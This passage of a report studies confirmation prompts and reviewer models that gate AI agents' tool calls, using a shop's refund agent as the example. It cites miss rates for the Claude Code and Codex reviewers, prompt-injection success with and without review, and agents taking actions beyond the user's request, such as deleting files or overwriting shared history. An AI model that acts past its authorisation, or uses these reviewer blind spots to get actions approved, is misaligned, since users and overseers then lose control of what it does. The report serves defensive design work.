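Most of the improvement came from adding information. The comparison between the last two interfaces matters most to designers because only the organisation of the facts differs, but the result is uncertain. After adjustment, organising by consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It also saved about five seconds per decision. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface, so one sentence about the consequence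 may be too short for such cases.

Even with the best interface, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests when half of the requests they saw were unsafe. The shop's staff would see far fewer unsafe requests. Suppose they review 100 refunds a day, one of which is wrong. At the best interface's rates, they would have about a three-in-four chance of stopping the wrong refund and would also refuse 14 good ones. Staff who hardly ever see a bad request would probably refuse fewer good and bad requests alike. The reviews would take about 55 minutes a day, compared with 27 minutes with the short description.

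### Whether people would refuse

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people without a software background on prompts that stated in plain words what data, recipient or amount each action involved. Each of the 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them.

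Participants who had to approve every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Of these participants, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Approval rates for the other six unrequested actions ranged from 21% to 35%. About a third of participants, for example, let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

The result undermines the fourth premise, because people often approve an unrequested action that they understand, particularly when it looks helpful. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Someone may be glad that the agent offered to phone the airport, and people are free to authorise more than they originally asked for. The simulation also involved no real money or files.

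In a second group, a model let eight of the actions run and sent the other ten to the participant for approval. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46% of the unrequested ones. Many unrequested calls can therefore still run even when an automated check sends every one of them to a person.

A third group set rules beforehand for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This rate may be high partly because people who chose "never" weren't asked. But even if everyone who got no prompt would have refused, the rate would have been 54%, still well above the first group's 40%, though some of the third group joined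 after random assignment had ended. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test that explanation.

### A second model as the reviewer

In automated review, software sends the proposed call to a second model, which allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. For most other actions, a model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it examines the same information again and reasons before it decides. If it still blocks the action, the planner gets the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

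The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and removes the functions' results because they may contain injected instructions.

Codex has a similar reviewer, but it runs only when an action would leave the sandbox. In an illustration from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and blocks seven. Codex finds another way to proceed in four of those cases and asks the user in the other three. With manual approval, the user would have seen 720 prompts.

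The companies have published these error rates:

| Reviewer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code | 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Codex | Artificial cases of an agent doing too much | Missed 9.7% |
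| Codex | Artificial prompt injections of three kinds | Missed 0.7% |
| Codex | Real actions that users had approved | Blocked 0.9% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for planning errors because it comes from real actions. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and it dates from an earlier version of the reviewer. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code's reviewer missed far more when requests left the scope or risk of an action unclear.

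Wang and colleagues object that a model guarding another model can fall for the same attacks. An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much a reviewer helps. In 720 attempts per model, prompt injection never succeeded against three Claude models with automated review. Without review, it succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so there were very few successful attacks for a reviewer to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 19% with full access and 5.8% with automated review. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

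Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview of automated review on 24 March, and OpenAI released its own version in April. Anthropic made automated review available to all Claude Code users in July and made it the default for individual and team subscriptions on 14 August. Recent versions of Claude Code start in this mode on every plan, though organisations can turn it off. Organisations with Anthropic's settings for health data start with manual approval instead. In late October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

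Software can also review calls without a model. The system behind Hossain and colleagues' fourth interface tracks which data went into each file and can block a forbidden transfer by itself. In a separate test with two small agents, it cut the malicious runs that ended in a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. However, the system needs a complete record of what the agent did, which real services may not provide.

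### Rules the reviewer was never told

A reviewer can't enforce a restriction that nobody has stated. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on deliberately vague requests. In one, a user asks to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets, and the correct answer is to delete only the user's own files, though the request doesn't say so.

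The three reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went too far and blocked 10% to 37% of the legitimate ones. Stronger models didn't reliably help. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the functions' results.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could change. For those 132 actions, the miss rate fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an action that went too far in 384 runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so this is the best result a clear instruction could achieve, and a user in a hurry would write a less complete one.

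Even with clear rules, the Codex reviewer sometimes recognised that an action lacked authorisation and approved it anyway. In one run it did this for 16 of 30 medium-risk actions, usually because it judged the damage small or easy to reverse.

Some tasks in a study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues involved cancelling jobs by number, and the number alone doesn't show whose job it is. Using a common procedure with several models, they found that reviewers with clear rules but no function results missed 60% of the wrong cancellations, compared with 4% when reviewers had the results. Similarly, a reviewer for the shop that sees only `issue_refund(order_id=4471)` can't tell which Ana will get the money. Giving it the whole order record would solve that but would also expose it to the comment field. The shop's code could instead look up the customer's name and the price and give the reviewer only those.

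### When to ask

A prompt is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the call is wrong, *r* is the chance that the reviewer would stop a wrong call, *L* is the loss that nobody could undo afterwards, and *c* is the cost of asking. Suppose staff time costs 20 euros an hour and a full prompt takes 33 seconds to read, so that asking costs 18 cents. If staff stop three out of four wrong refunds, the expected savings are:

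| Refund | Chance it is wrong | Loss nobody can undo | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 euros, one matching customer | 1% | 39 euros | 0.29 euros |
| 39 euros, two customers named Ana | 50% | 39 euros | 14.63 euros |
| 800 euros, one matching customer | 1% | 800 euros | 6.00 euros |
| 39 euros, with a cancellation that nearly always works | 1% | 4 euros | 0.03 euros |

The probabilities here are invented, and the formula leaves out good calls that staff refuse by mistake. But it shows why doubt about what the user meant is often the best reason to ask for confirmation. The saving also depends heavily on whether staff read the prompt. If they stop only one wrong refund in seven, roughly what Anthropic's testers managed, the saving in the first row falls below 6 cents, while even the 16 seconds that reviewers spent on the shortest prompt would cost 9 cents.

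Published guidance for developers uses similar criteria. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running low-risk, reversible actions automatically, notifying the user about medium-risk ones, and asking about actions that are high-risk, costly or irreversible. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) blocks forbidden actions first, then allows the low-risk ones, and asks about whatever remains. It sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Neither scheme makes doubt about the user's intent a separate criterion, so the shop should add it:

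| Call | Rule |
|---|---|
| `find_order` | Run it |
| `issue_refund`, one matching order | Hold it for ten minutes, and notify staff so that they can cancel it |
| `issue_refund`, several matching orders | Ask which customer |
| `issue_refund`, above the fixed limit | Refuse, with no option to approve |
| `send_email` | Send it once the refund has gone through |
| `update_address` | Run it if the staff member typed the new address, and ask otherwise |
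| `delete_customer` | Always ask, showing the customer's name and number of orders |

The framework should apply the third rule itself whenever `find_order` returns more than one order, since planners often guess when they should ask. Asking "Which Ana?" and showing both names and addresses is also better than a yes-or-no prompt, because staff can't just click "yes" out of habit.

On longer tasks, developers must also decide how often to ask for confirmation. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checking only at the end with checking at points chosen by a model of how long errors take to find and repair. Checking along the way reduced task time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. The study measured time rather than harm and assumed that people could redo faulty work, so its method of timing checks doesn't suit calls that nobody can undo.

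If staff see too many prompts, the shop should change the functions or limits that cause them. OpenAI similarly advises adjusting the Codex sandbox so that routine work needs no review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn to stop prompting for actions the user always approves. That is risky when the action can do damage, because a user who approves everything out of fatigue would teach the software to approve everything too.

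The shop can use Anthropic's method to test whether its confirmation prompts work. The software could occasionally show a staff member a request for an obviously wrong refund, with the payment disconnected, and record the answer. If most staff approve these requests, the prompts aren't preventing wrong refunds.
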